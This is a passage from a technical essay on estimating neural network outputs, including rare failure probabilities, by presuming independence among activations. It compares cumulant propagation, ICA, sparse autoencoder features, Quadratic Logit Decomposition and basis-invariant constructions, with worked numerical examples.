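Higher-order cumulants matter most in the tails. Suppose a neuron's input has mean 0, variance 1 and a third-order cumulant of 0.1. To first order, this slight skew does not change the average after ReLU, because the third Hermite coefficient of ReLU is zero at mean 0. The probability that the input exceeds a threshold t, however, increases by about

(0.1/6)(t² − 1)φ(t),

where φ is the standard normal density. For t = 3, the increase is 0.0006, on top of a Gaussian probability of 0.00135, so the tail grows by 44 percent. With a third-order cumulant of −0.3, the same formula gives a negative probability, one of the impossible results that can follow from a list of cumulants without a matching distribution.

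Wu and colleagues tested such cases by replacing the last ReLU of a network with a function that equals 1 if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so its average is the probability that the input exceeds 3. On 205 random networks of width 256, they compared the factorized algorithm at K = 3 with an estimate from 5,695 samples, which takes a similar number of operations.

That many samples can barely detect an event with a probability of 1 in 5,695, and for rarer events plain sampling does worse than always guessing zero. Cumulant propagation kept its relative error below 30 percent for events 100 times rarer, or about 2 in a million. It outperformed every alternative until the events were nearly 10,000 times rarer. Beyond that point, no method did much better than guessing zero.

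Two of the alternatives help explain the advantage. One used samples to estimate the mean and variance of the final input and then assumed a Gaussian tail. It performed about as well as propagating means and covariances without samples, so most of the error came from the missing higher-order cumulants. The other also estimated the third-order cumulant from samples, which helped, but less than calculating it from the weights.

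### Trained networks

Training removes the main justification for these simplifications. The bounds on cumulant sizes and the use of traces both assume that each weight matrix is random and unrelated to the activations it reads. In the earlier example of a layer with 256 activations, each with variance 1 and every pair with correlation 0.1, the trace gives the right variance on average for a random weight vector, but if all 256 weights are equal, the true variance is 26.5 times what the trace implies. A random vector will almost never point in that direction, but training may well produce one that does if the sum of the activations is useful.

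Wu and colleagues saw weaker results when they used the estimates for training. They trained a width-8 network to imitate a random width-16 network by following the gradient of the estimated loss. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training with a similar amount of computation. They suggest two possible reasons. The first is that the algorithm's guarantees do not cover partly trained networks. The second is that its errors are systematic, so they may build up over many steps, while sampling errors tend to cancel.

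In a trained network, a few specific higher-order cumulants may matter far more than the rest. Let S₁ and S₂ be independent random signs and let S₃ = S₁S₂. Any two of the three are independent, so all covariances are zero. A neuron that computes ReLU(S₁ + S₂ + S₃ − 2) is active only when all three are +1, which happens with probability 1/4. Treating the signs as independent gives 1/8. Including one more number, the third-order cumulant κ(S₁, S₂, S₃) = 1, corrects the estimate.

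ARC hopes to handle such cases with advice that specifies which higher-order cumulants the estimator should track. This advice would change slightly with each training step. In one proposal, the advice describes a more structured distribution from which the trained weights could plausibly have come, and the estimator treats the weights as random only where that structure does not determine them. ARC does not think this proposal works exactly as stated. It describes the extension to trained networks as essential and much harder than the random case.

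If the advice is a list of entries to track, the estimate depends on the basis again. Rotating the first two axes of the example by 45 degrees gives the coordinates U = (S₁ + S₂)/√2, V = (S₁ − S₂)/√2 and S₃. The joint cumulant of these three coordinates is 0, and the dependence appears instead as κ(U, U, S₃) = 1 and κ(V, V, S₃) = −1. Advice to track only the entry (1, 2, 3) therefore gives the estimator all the information it needs in the original basis but none of it in the rotated one.

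## In which basis is the independence assumption most accurate?

An estimator that tracks only a few dependencies works best in a basis where few exist. Total correlation measures how much the coordinates in a basis depend on each other. It is the sum of their individual entropies minus their joint entropy, which equals the KL divergence from the true distribution to the product of its marginals. It is zero only if the coordinates are independent.

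Two jointly Gaussian activations with correlation ρ have a total correlation of −½ log₂(1 − ρ²) bits. For ρ = 0.9 this is 1.2 bits, and the 45-degree rotation reduces it to zero. Two random signs have a total correlation of zero, but the variables U and V made from them have a total correlation of 1.5 + 1.5 − 2 = 1 bit, even though U and V are uncorrelated.

| Coordinates | Dependence they remove | What finding them takes |
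|---|---|---|
| Neurons | None in particular | Nothing |
| Principal components | Correlation | The covariance matrix |
| Whitened coordinates | Correlation, with every further rotation still open | The covariance matrix |
| Independent components | As much as any rotation of the whitened coordinates can | Higher-order statistics or many samples |
| Sparse learned features | No guaranteed amount | Training a separate network on many samples |

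### From neurons to independent components

Using the neuron basis requires no extra computation, and an estimator has to return to it at every activation function anyway. But there is no general reason to expect neurons to be independent. If a network represents a concept as a direction that involves many neurons, all of their activations shift together when the concept's strength changes.

Principal components are the coordinates of the activations along the eigenvectors of their covariance matrix. They are uncorrelated, so diagonal propagation in this basis is exact for Gaussian activations. If the activations aren't Gaussian, the components can still depend on each other in other ways. Once the covariance matrix is known, finding the principal components for n neurons takes time proportional to n³.

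Whitening also divides each principal component by its standard deviation, which turns the covariance matrix into the identity. Rotating the whitened coordinates leaves this matrix unchanged, so whitening does not determine a single basis. The pairs S₁, S₂ and U, V are both whitened coordinates for the same four dots, so means and covariances cannot distinguish them, but S₁ and S₂ are independent while U and V have 1 bit of dependence.

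Independent component analysis (ICA) uses this freedom to look for the rotation with the least total correlation. A rotation does not change the joint entropy, so this is the rotation that minimizes the sum of the coordinates' individual entropies. Every whitened coordinate has variance 1, and the Gaussian has the highest entropy of any continuous distribution with a given variance. ICA therefore looks for coordinates that are as far from Gaussian as possible.

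Suppose the activations are a mixture x = As, where A is an invertible matrix and the entries of s, called sources, are independent. ICA can then identify the sources, up to their order, signs and scales, if at most one of them is Gaussian. This follows from the Darmois–Skitovich theorem, since a rotation that mixes two sources keeps them independent only if both are Gaussian. With two or more Gaussian sources, ICA cannot determine which rotation of them is the original. This ambiguity is a problem for interpreting the sources but not for an independence-based estimate, because whitened Gaussian sources are independent in every rotation.

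The more serious problem is that a layer with n neurons may not have n independent sources. ICA still returns a basis in that case, but its coordinates remain partly dependent.

### ICA on language models

*ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, 2026) applied ICA to GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B, using a million residual-stream activations from each layer. The standard algorithm often failed to converge, and on GPT-2 Small it converged for only 2 of 12 layers. Dividing each activation vector by its length before fitting raised this to 8, and a looser criterion that ignores the slowest 5 percent of components raised it to 10. For layers that still failed, Liu and Han halved the number of components until the fit succeeded, so those layers have a set of directions but not a complete basis.

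They then measured excess kurtosis, which was close to zero along random directions, higher along directions learned by sparse autoencoders, and highest along ICA directions. The gap between ICA and random directions suggests that ICA's coordinates are less dependent than those from an arbitrary rotation, although kurtosis is only a rough substitute for entropy. The gap between ICA and sparse autoencoders does not support a similar conclusion, because the entropy argument compares rotations of the same whitened coordinates, and a sparse autoencoder's directions are not such a rotation.

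An estimator that used these components would also need a separate model of activation lengths, because the fit describes only activations of length 1. The fit also relies on a million sampled activations, which could easily contain no example of a rare failure. In principle, one could instead propagate fourth-order cumulants and find the rotation by looking for the basis in which mixed entries such as κ(U, U, V, V) vanish, but a wide layer has far too many of these cumulants to track.

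### More features than dimensions

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) approximates an activation vector as a weighted sum of learned directions, with most weights equal to zero. It usually has many more directions than the activation space has dimensions. The directions then do not form a basis, because many different sets of weights produce the same vector, and the SAE's encoder determines which set is used.

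A description that uses more directions than there are dimensions can have independent coefficients even when no basis does. An example is three independent, non-Gaussian features whose directions lie in a plane, with no two parallel. A linear coordinate on the plane is zero along only one line, so it depends on at least two of the three features. Any two coordinates therefore depend on at least one feature in common, and by the Darmois–Skitovich theorem they are dependent, so no basis of the plane has independent coordinates.

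An estimator can use such a description directly. Christiano, Matolcsi and Robinson, in *Analytically Learning Variational Auto-Encoders*, model the activations of a layer as

x = Bz + noise,

where the entries of z are independent features, the columns of B are their directions, and the noise is Gaussian with the same variance in every direction. Each feature can have a distribution of any shape. Christiano did his part of the work at the Alignment Research Center, before April 2024.

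Their method learns the features of each layer from those of the previous one, without running the network on any input. It assumes that each step of the network is nonlinear in only one direction:

f(x) = Ax + wψ(u · Ax),

where ψ is a function such as ReLU. The component of x along any given direction is a sum of independent terms, so its distribution follows from combining the terms' distributions one at a time. The same works for the joint distribution of a few components. The training loss breaks up into terms that each depend on only a few components, which makes it possible to calculate the loss and minimize it. The fitted features then serve as the input description for the next step.

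The loss is that of a variational autoencoder, a model that encodes each activation as a probability distribution over features and then decodes it. This loss is an upper bound on the cross-entropy between the true distribution and the modeled one. An ordinary SAE that penalizes the sum of its feature strengths already assumes that the features are independent and exponentially distributed, because under that assumption it minimizes the same kind of loss, apart from scale and a constant.

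The result is an existence proof, and its drawbacks are substantial:

- A layer with n neurons takes n steps, one for each neuron, and every step can add error.
- A good fit at each step does not guarantee a good fit after several.
- Even a step that changes nothing can introduce an error. If the input consists of two binary features whose directions are close together, the fitted model does not reproduce their distribution exactly.

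Feature independence is itself a strong assumption. Many interpretability researchers assume that activations are sums of feature directions, but this does not imply that the features occur independently.

### Are learned features independent?

Learned features might be closer to independent than neurons, because a network may spread each concept over many neurons. Those neurons would then be strongly dependent even if the concepts occur more or less separately. But recent measurements show that SAE features can also depend strongly on each other.

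One reason is that some concepts vary along a curve instead of a single direction. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel et al., 2026) describes how an SAE can cover such a curve with features that each respond to only part of it. For example, language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. Suppose seven features each respond to a different day, and every input mentions exactly one day, with equal probability. Exactly one feature is then always active, but treating the features as independent gives this a probability of only 0.40, and gives a probability of 0.34 that none is active.

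Bhalla and colleagues looked for such groups by fitting an Ising model, which assigns a coupling strength to each pair of features based on how often they are active together. On synthetic data with known curved concepts, the couplings formed blocks that matched the concepts. This suggests that groups of features may be closer to independent than single features are. An estimator could track the dependence within each group and presume independence only between groups.

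*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025) found that features active on many inputs tend to form pairs pointing in opposite directions. If the activation's component along their shared line is a standard normal variable u, the two features are ReLU(u) and ReLU(−u), which are never active together. Their difference is u, which has variance 1, but treating them as independent gives a variance of only 0.68.

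Features at different positions in the input are also related. *Priors in Time* (2025) shows that the usual SAE objective assumes independence from one token to the next, although text has strong temporal structure. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026) show the same for neighboring patches of an image in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*. In the vision model DINOv2, a patch's neighbors explained more of its activation than the same number of random patches from the same image. Mencattini and colleagues then trained SAEs with an added preference for features that extend across neighboring patches. On synthetic data, these SAEs recovered the true concepts better than standard SAEs in 288 of 300 settings.

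Dependence between features can also prevent an SAE from finding the true features. In the synthetic tests of *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025), an SAE recovered n true features reliably only when a measure of how often they occur together stayed below 1/√n, which is 1/16 for 256 features. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) reports that most types of SAE reconstructed activations better as the correlations between the true features increased. This fits earlier evidence that SAEs can improve reconstruction by mixing correlated features into one direction. Good reconstruction therefore does not show that an SAE has found the true features.

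The learned features also vary between training runs. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) found that even in a comparison of nine SAEs, about 35 percent of features appeared in only one. An estimate that assumes these features are independent could therefore change with the random seed.

None of these studies compares the total dependence among neurons with that among SAE features for the same activations, so it is still an open question whether the features are more independent than the neurons.

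### A test on rare outputs

Wu and Hilton (2024) tested an independence assumption in a deliberately chosen basis in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They estimated how often a small language model would rank a particular token highest as its next word, given random inputs. They used models with one, two and four layers and eight input distributions, such as random English words or hexadecimal characters. For each distribution, they picked 256 target tokens with true probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. Each method was limited to about 65,000 runs of the model, so plain sampling would almost always have returned zero.

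Their method, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), works as follows:

1. Run the model on n random inputs and record the final activation vector, from which a last matrix computes a score (a logit) for every token.
2. Whiten these vectors, using the covariance matrix of the sample.
3. Choose a direction d, and split each whitened vector into a part a along d and a part b perpendicular to it.
4. Presume that a and b are independent, and combine every a with every b to get n² synthetic vectors.
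5. Return the fraction of synthetic vectors for which the target token has the highest logit.

Unlike the other methods described so far, QLD runs the network and presumes independence only at the end. For a given b, the values of a that make the target win form a single interval, so after sorting the a values once, a quick search can count those inside it without checking all n² combinations. With 65,000 samples there are about 4 billion combinations, enough to detect probabilities far below 1 in 65,000.

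Whitening makes a and b uncorrelated for every choice of d, so it does not help in choosing d. Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* explains that QLD needs a and b to be independent and to contribute about equally to the rare output. A Gaussian example shows why the second condition matters. Among 65,000 samples, the largest value in any one direction is typically about 4.3 standard deviations. If the output depends only on a, no combination of a and b exceeds that value, and QLD cannot detect events much rarer than 1 in 100,000. If the output depends equally on a and on one component of b, the largest values of both can combine to reach (4.3 + 4.3)/√2, or about 6.1 standard deviations, where the tail probability is below 1 in a billion.

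After trying several candidates, Wu and Hilton chose the direction of the shortest whitened vector that makes the model output the target token. If the activations were Gaussian, this vector would be the most likely activation to produce that token. The target token has to beat every other token, so the output depends on thousands of linear thresholds, and b, the component perpendicular to the chosen direction, affects which of them a, the component along it, must exceed. If there were only one threshold, the shortest vector would be perpendicular to it, b would contribute nothing, and the rule would fail.

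The main alternative was importance sampling, which draws inputs that are more likely to produce the target and then corrects for having favored them. Wu and Hilton tested two versions, one that adjusts each input token separately and one that takes account of interactions between tokens. The average results had the same order for all three model sizes:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Importance sampling (both versions) | Best; the simpler version did better on smaller models, the other on larger ones |
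| QLD | Worse than importance sampling, clearly better than plain sampling |
| Gaussian fit to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit | Barely better than plain sampling |
| Plain sampling | Equivalent to guessing the same probability for every token |

Before scoring, Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a fitted curve, partly because an estimate of zero would have made the loss infinite. The adjustment can also correct an estimator that is consistently too high or too low. The scores therefore measure how well a method distinguishes more likely tokens from less likely ones, but not whether the independence assumption gave the right probabilities.

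QLD's advantage over the Gaussian fit shows that the shape of the distribution matters, as well as its mean and variance. In *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) recalls that the project began with a Gaussian model of the logits, which did not capture the tails. Splitting the activations into two parts turned out to be the useful element of that approach.

Any dependence between a and b can cause an error in QLD that more samples do not remove. In the random-signs example, if d points along U, QLD assigns positive probability to combinations of U and V that never occur. If d points along S₁, QLD is exact in the limit of infinitely many samples. Whitening permits both choices. Wu and Hilton's rule selects d by its relevance to the target, without measuring the dependence between a and b, so a search for a more independent split might improve the estimates.

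### Can one basis serve every quantity?

If the coordinates are fully independent in some basis, and the estimator keeps the full distribution of each coordinate, then the distribution it assumes in that basis is the true one. That basis is therefore suitable for estimating any quantity. If no such basis exists, the best choice can depend on which quantity is being estimated.

For example, if (x, y) is uniformly distributed on a circle of radius 1, x + y never exceeds 1.42, but treating x and y as independent gives an 8.5 percent probability that it exceeds 1.5. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees puts one of them along x + y and gives the correct probability, zero. However, assuming independence in the rotated basis gives an 8.5 percent probability that x exceeds 1.06, which is also impossible, while the original basis correctly gives zero.

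More generally, an estimate of anything that depends on a single direction is exact if that direction is one of the axes and we know the distribution along it. But a basis for an n-dimensional space has only n axes. GPT-2 Small's residual stream has 768 dimensions, and its vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so no basis can include a separate direction for each token. QLD avoids this limit by using a new direction for each target.

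A low total correlation does not guarantee an accurate estimate of a rare event's probability, because total correlation is an average over all inputs. If its value is T, measured with natural logarithms, then by Pinsker's inequality presuming independence changes the probability of any event by at most √(T/2). When T is 0.0002, this bound is 0.01, which is 10,000 times larger than a probability of one in a million. The coordinates in a basis can therefore be almost independent on typical inputs and still give a useless estimate of how likely a rare failure is.

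Learned features have the same weakness. The Alignment Research Center gives the example of a "lethality" feature, which might be informative about catastrophic behavior but almost useless for modeling typical inputs. Such a feature would barely reduce an average loss, so training to minimize that loss may not find it, even if the loss is calculated without sampling. The organization wants to replace the KL divergence with a loss that gives more weight to differences affecting the probability of catastrophe, but it does not yet know how to define one.

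## Can an estimate be made the same in every basis?

At least five constructions give an estimate that does not depend on the basis. They differ in how much compute they need and in which changes of coordinates leave the estimate unchanged. Some achieve invariance by discarding almost all of the estimator's information about the activations.

### Which changes should leave the estimate alone?

Suppose T is a change of coordinates that leaves a network's function unchanged. An estimator is invariant to a class of such changes if it returns the same number before and after every T in the class. The estimator receives only the rewritten network, not T, so it cannot simply undo the change.

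| Class of changes | New coordinates | Estimates that stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering and positive rescaling | The old coordinates in any order, each times a positive number | Diagonal propagation |
| Rotations | Qx, where QᵀQ = I | Those that use only the trace of the covariance matrix |
| Invertible linear maps | Mx | Covariance propagation with an exact nonlinear step |
| Smooth invertible maps | T(x), which may be curved | None that work by replacing each distribution with a simpler one |

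The last row holds because smooth invertible maps can turn a Gaussian into any well-behaved distribution. In one dimension, the map sends each percentile of the Gaussian to the same percentile of the other distribution, and it is smooth and invertible if that distribution has a smooth, positive density. A similar construction works one coordinate at a time in higher dimensions. So if a family of approximating distributions contains a Gaussian and is closed under all smooth invertible maps, it contains every well-behaved distribution, and replacing a distribution with the closest member of the family simplifies nothing. The constructions below therefore aim for invariance to linear maps at most.

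### Keeping every cumulant up to some order

An estimator that tracks all cumulants up to order K and computes the nonlinear step exactly gives the same answer after any invertible linear map. But the storage it needs grows as nᴷ for a layer with n coordinates. With 4,096 coordinates, the distinct third-order cumulants take up 46 gigabytes at four bytes each, and the fourth-order ones take up 47 terabytes.

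For K of 3 or more, Wu and colleagues' factorized algorithm reduces storage to about nᴷ⁻¹ numbers, but it relies on the neuron basis, so it lacks the general invariance.

Invariance also holds at every K, including values too low to give an accurate estimate. In the earlier example with three random signs, where S₃ = S₁S₂, the true average of ReLU(S₁ + S₂ + S₃ − 2) is 0.25. Covariance propagation treats the ReLU's input as Gaussian with mean −2 and variance 3, and returns 0.107 in every linear basis.

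### Keeping only what rotations cannot change

The trace of the covariance matrix is a single number, and updating it takes little more time than reading the weights. A more detailed summary would keep all n eigenvalues, which rotations also leave unchanged. But the eigenvalues give only the variance of the activations along each principal axis, not the directions of those axes.

This loss can cause large errors. In the earlier layer with two activations of correlation 0.9, ReLU(X₁ + X₂) averages 0.778 and ReLU(X₁ − X₂) averages 0.178. Both weight vectors have length √2. An estimator that uses only the eigenvalues and this length must give both outputs the same estimate, which is off by at least 0.3 for one of them.

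It leaves out the alignment between the weights and the activations. The variance of the neuron's input, wᵀΣw, includes this alignment and is also unaffected by rotation, because w rotates along with the activations. But computing this variance for an arbitrary w requires all of Σ.

### Computing a standard basis

Another approach is to convert every version of a network to the same standard coordinates before making the estimate. Machine learning researchers call this canonicalization and use it to make models ignore irrelevant changes, such as the orientation of a molecule. Any estimator applied after this conversion gives the same estimate in every basis.

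The eigenvectors of the covariance matrix could serve as a standard basis, but they are not always unique. A rule that treats all neurons alike sometimes cannot fix even an eigenvector's sign. For example, swapping two neurons turns the eigenvector (1, −1) into its negative, (−1, 1). *A Canonicalization Perspective on Invariant and Equivariant Learning* (2024) notes that some eigenvectors have no single standard form that respects reordering of the coordinates. The sign ambiguity does not affect diagonal propagation, because flipping an axis leaves its variance unchanged.

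Equal eigenvalues cause a more serious problem. For the random signs S₁ and S₂, every basis is an eigenbasis. Suppose the output is ReLU(√2S₁), and the estimator keeps each coordinate's exact distribution but presumes independence. If we stretch S₁ slightly, the eigenvectors are the original axes and the estimate is about 0.707, which is correct. If we make the two signs agree slightly more often than they disagree, the eigenvectors lie at 45 degrees and the estimate is about 0.530. Both changes can be as small as we like, so two almost identical distributions can give estimates 25% apart.

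A better rule cannot remove all such jumps. In *Equivariant Frames and the Impossibility of Continuous Canonicalization*, Dym, Lawrence and Siegel (2024) proved that no rule for choosing a standard orientation for sets of n points in d dimensions is continuous if n is greater than d, whether or not reflections count as rotations. A layer's activations on n inputs form such a set. A single point is easier, because one can always rotate it onto the first axis, keeping its distance from the origin.

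Their remedy is to average over several orientations, with weights that change smoothly as the points move. For n points in d dimensions, the number of orientations their construction needs grows roughly as nᵈ⁻¹. That is up to about a million for 1,000 points in three dimensions, and the growth with d makes the construction infeasible for a wide layer.

Discontinuity can also reduce the benefit of canonicalization for learned models. In *When and How to Canonize*, Sverdlov, Hordan and colleagues (2026) derived upper bounds on the gap between a model's training error and its error on new data. The bound is as good as for a model that is invariant by design if the standard form is well chosen, but it can be as bad as for a model with no invariance if the form is badly discontinuous.

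### The Local Interaction Basis

A covariance matrix describes how activations vary but not whether later layers use that variation. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, proposed a standard basis that takes both into account. It uses two matrices:

- G is the average of ffᵀ over a dataset, where f is the vector of a layer's activations.
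- M is the average of ggᵀ, summed over the network's outputs, where g is the gradient of an output with respect to f.

To construct the basis, one first whitens the activations, which turns G into the identity. One then rotates to the eigenvectors of M, which leaves G unchanged, and rescales each coordinate according to its influence on the output. This removes directions with no variation or no influence.

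The resulting basis is the same under every invertible linear map, apart from the signs of its axes, because activations and gradients transform in opposite ways. An invertible map R turns G into RGRᵀ and M into (R⁻¹)ᵀMR⁻¹, so GM becomes R(GM)R⁻¹, which has the same eigenvalues. After whitening, two versions of the layer can differ only by a rotation, and M rotates with them, so its eigenvectors represent the same features. If two eigenvalues are equal, however, their axes can still rotate freely.

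This basis can differ from the principal components. For two activations with correlation 0.9 and the output ReLU(X₁), the principal components are X₁ + X₂ and X₁ − X₂, up to scale. The new coordinates are X₁, which alone determines the output, and X₂ − 0.9X₁, which is uncorrelated with X₁.

The derivation relies on two presumptions of independence, for which the paper cites Christiano and colleagues. One is that activations and gradients can be averaged separately, and the other is that different layers can be treated separately.

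A companion paper, *The Local Interaction Basis* (Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2024), tested a variant of the method that replaces the gradients of the final output with gradients of the next layer's features and works backward from the last layer. The variant was meant to find features that are easier to interpret and that interact with only a few features in the next layer. The paper used principal components as the baseline.

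| Network | Result compared with principal components |
|---|---|
| Five transformers trained to add numbers modulo 113 | Fewer features with no apparent use in the middle layer (3 against 14 in total); fewer necessary interactions across attention in all five, but across the MLP in only three |
| Five small image classifiers | Fewer necessary interactions in every layer |
| TinyStories-1M, a very small language model | Fewer necessary interactions across attention and MLP layers |
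| GPT-2 Small | Slightly fewer necessary interactions in some layers; features no easier to interpret |

The method's clearest success was on the image classifiers. In each layer, it found a single direction that separated animals from vehicles, while principal components spread this distinction over several directions. When Bushnaq and colleagues corrected the activation along this direction to match the true category, one classifier's accuracy rose from 47.6 to 54.6 percent, which supports their interpretation of the direction.

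On GPT-2 Small, they could remove 80 to 95 percent of the interactions in either basis without raising the loss by more than 0.1, but the remaining interactions were too dense to interpret. They concluded that the method does not achieve its goal on language models. The invariance proof also applies to language models, so invariance was not enough to make the basis useful.

These experiments did not test estimates of average outputs. For such estimates, the main advantage of the Local Interaction Basis is the same as that of principal components: its coordinates are uncorrelated. Having few interactions with the next layer does not make features statistically independent. Computing the basis also requires running the network on data. For GPT-2 Small, this took 51 million tokens for the activations, 512,000 for the gradients and about 24 GPU-hours.

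Bushnaq and colleagues suspected that language models have more features than dimensions, in which case no basis could separate them all. They wanted to extend the method to such cases, but Bushnaq and Braun's later work decomposes a network's weights instead of choosing axes for its activations. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced a method that writes the weights as a sum of components, only a few of which should be needed for any input. The method required a lot of computation and was sensitive to its settings. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) reduced both problems. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) then applied a third version to a language model with 67 million parameters. This version trains the components so that the output is preserved even when an adversary chooses which of the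 unneeded ones to remove.

Decomposing weights avoids part of the basis problem. If W = P₁ + P₂ + …, then QW = QP₁ + QP₂ + …, so a decomposition of one version of the network carries over to any rotated version. Removing a component has the same effect on the output in both versions, and the rank of each component, which the first method penalizes, does not change. The training procedure that searches for the components may still depend on the axes, as Adam does. These methods identify which weights a network uses on a given input but do not estimate its average output.

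### Approximating only at the neurons

An estimator could also avoid choosing a basis where the architecture doesn't fix one. It would multiply consecutive linear maps into a single matrix and presume independence only among neurons, where the activation function fixes the basis. Neither rotations between linear maps nor the symmetries of ReLU would then change a diagonal estimate.

In the small network from the first section, x₁ + x₂ equals 1.8z₁ + 0.6z₂, where z₁ and z₂ are independent. Diagonal propagation on the combined map gives the sum a variance of 3.24 + 0.36 = 3.6, which is exact. Kuang and Lin give a more extreme example, in which a linear layer copies one standard normal input m times and the next layer averages the copies. The output equals the input, so its variance is 1, but treating the copies as independent gives a variance of 1/m. Combining the two layers removes this error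 too.

If the m copies instead pass through ReLU, the layers cannot be combined. The true variance of the average is 0.341, while diagonal propagation gives 0.341/m. So even this estimate can change when the function does not. For example, replacing one neuron with two identical copies and halving their outgoing weights halves the neuron's estimated contribution to the variance of the next layer. This replacement changes the number of neurons, so it is not in any of the classes in the table at the start of this section.

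In a residual network, the linear maps do not form a simple chain. Leaving out attention and normalization, the inputs to the neurons in layer k are

Wₖ(x₀ + V₁a₁ + … + Vₖ₋₁aₖ₋₁),

where x₀ is the initial residual stream, aⱼ contains the neuron outputs of layer j, Vⱼ writes them to the stream, and Wₖ reads from it. Every earlier neuron thus has a direct linear path to every later one. Combining these maps exactly is equivalent to tracking the full covariance matrix of the stream while presuming that all neurons are independent. With 768 stream dimensions, this takes 768 times as many multiplications as diagonal propagation in the stream's own coordinates.

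The presumption also becomes much stronger. In a network with the dimensions of GPT-2 Small, the neurons in the last layer read from 33,792 earlier neurons, and the estimator treats all of them as independent of one another and of the initial stream. But later neurons depend on earlier ones, so this presumption can be badly wrong, as it was for x + ReLU(x).

Restoring only the covariances between the stream and the neurons can make the estimate worse. Consider x − ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), with the two ReLUs computed by separate neurons. Each neuron's output has variance 0.341 and a covariance of 0.5 with x. If we include these values but set the covariance between the two neurons to zero, the estimated variance of the output is 1 + 2 × 0.341 − 2(0.5 + 0.5) = −0.318, which is impossible. The true variance is 0.363. Including all the covariances among the neurons fixes this, but the method is then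 covariance propagation.

Normalization also interrupts the linear path, because it divides the stream by a quantity that depends on every coordinate. Bushnaq and colleagues had the same problem with the Local Interaction Basis, so they made the variance used by layer normalization a separate feature and left it out of the change of basis.

### Averaging over all rotations

The last approach is to make the approximation in every rotated basis and average the results, so that no basis has a special role. Dym and colleagues point out that such averaging preserves continuity, so it also avoids the jumps that come from choosing a standard basis. Averaging does not extend to all invertible linear maps, because they can stretch space without limit and so have no uniform probability distribution to average over.

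For diagonal propagation, we can calculate the average exactly. In a basis with axes q₁, …, qₙ, the method replaces Σ by the sum of qₖqₖᵀ(qₖᵀΣqₖ) over all k. When the rotation is uniformly random, each qₖ is a uniformly random unit vector q, so the average is

n E[qqᵀ(qᵀΣq)].

This expression is linear in Σ and has no preferred direction, so it must have the form aΣ + b tr(Σ)I for some numbers a and b. Two simple cases determine a and b.

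1. If Σ = I, diagonal propagation is exact in every basis, so a + nb = 1.
2. If only the first coordinate varies, with variance 1, the top left entry of the average is n E[q₁⁴], so a + b = n E[q₁⁴]. To find E[q₁⁴], write a vector g of n independent standard normal variables as its length times q. The length and direction are independent, E[g₁⁴] = 3, and the average fourth power of the length is n(n + 2). Therefore E[q₁⁴] = 3/(n(n + 2)), and a + b = 3/(n + 2).

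Solving these gives a = 2/(n + 2) and b = 1/(n + 2). Averaged over all rotations, diagonal propagation replaces Σ by

(2Σ + tr(Σ)I)/(n + 2).

Every covariance is multiplied by 2/(n + 2). For n = 2 this factor is one half, which matches the average of sin² 2θ from the formula for two activations. For n = 256 it is about 0.008, and the variances all move almost to their common average.

For two activations with correlation 0.9, the averaged covariance is 0.45, and the estimate for ReLU(X₁ + X₂) is 0.679. Averaging the final estimates instead of the covariance matrices gives 0.675. The true value is 0.778. Calculating the averaged matrix also requires Σ, so this approach needs the same information as covariance propagation but discards most of it.

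Averaging the final estimates guarantees a squared error no larger than the average squared error across the bases. Averaging removes the part of the error that varies from basis to basis and leaves the part that all bases share. In a wide layer, the estimate in almost every rotated basis misses nearly all of the covariance, so most of the error is shared.

The earlier layer of 256 Gaussian activations, with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.1 between every pair, shows how much invariant methods can differ in accuracy. The table gives estimates for the ReLU of each of two weighted sums, one that adds all the activations and one that subtracts half of them from the other half.

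| Method | Invariant to | All added | Half subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| True average | | 32.9 | 6.06 |
| Covariance propagation | Invertible linear maps | 32.9 | 6.06 |
| Mean propagation | Invertible linear maps | 0 | 0 |
| Diagonal propagation in the covariance eigenbasis | Rotations | 32.9 | 6.06 |
| Trace only | Rotations | 6.38 | 6.38 |
| Diagonal propagation, with the covariance matrix averaged over rotations | Rotations | 6.99 | 6.38 |

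Invariance to changes of basis is neither necessary nor sufficient for an accurate estimate. Covariance propagation and mean propagation are invariant to the same changes, but covariance propagation is exact and mean propagation returns zero. Diagonal propagation lacks this invariance, yet it is exact for the first output in a basis with an axis along (1, 1, …, 1).

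## Is basis dependence a defect or a legitimate choice?

Estimates that presume independence can disagree even when the axes stay the same, as in the earlier example of two circuits for x⁴. These estimates presume independence among the intermediate quantities in a calculation, and rewriting the calculation replaces those quantities, just as a rotation replaces a layer's coordinates.

### One quantity, several calculations

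Christiano and colleagues demonstrate the simplest estimator of this kind on a small logic circuit. Its inputs z₁, z₂ and z₃ are independent random bits, and the estimator calculates each gate's probability of outputting 1 by treating that gate's inputs as independent. The last gate is an XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Those inputs come from two AND gates, each with an estimated 3/8 probability of outputting 1, so the estimate for the circuit is 2 × 3/8 × 5/8 = 30/64. But the AND gates share an input and usually agree. The circuit outputs 1 only for (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1), so the true probability is 2/8.

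The formula (z₁ XOR z₃) AND NOT z₂ describes the same function. Both halves are 1 with probability 1/2, and multiplying them gives exactly 1/4. Each input appears only once in this formula, so the inputs to every gate really are independent. A third version lists the two successful cases:

(z₁ AND NOT z₂ AND NOT z₃) OR (z₃ AND NOT z₁ AND NOT z₂).

Each bracket has probability 1/8, and treating the brackets as independent gives 1 − (7/8)² = 15/64. One function therefore has estimates of 30/64, 16/64 and 15/64.

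The differences can be far larger. Wu uses Mark Xu's example of estimating the number of valid Sudoku grids, in which every row, column and 3 × 3 box contains each of the digits 1 to 9 once. There are about 6.67 × 10²¹ such grids.

| What the estimate treats as independent | Formula | Estimate |
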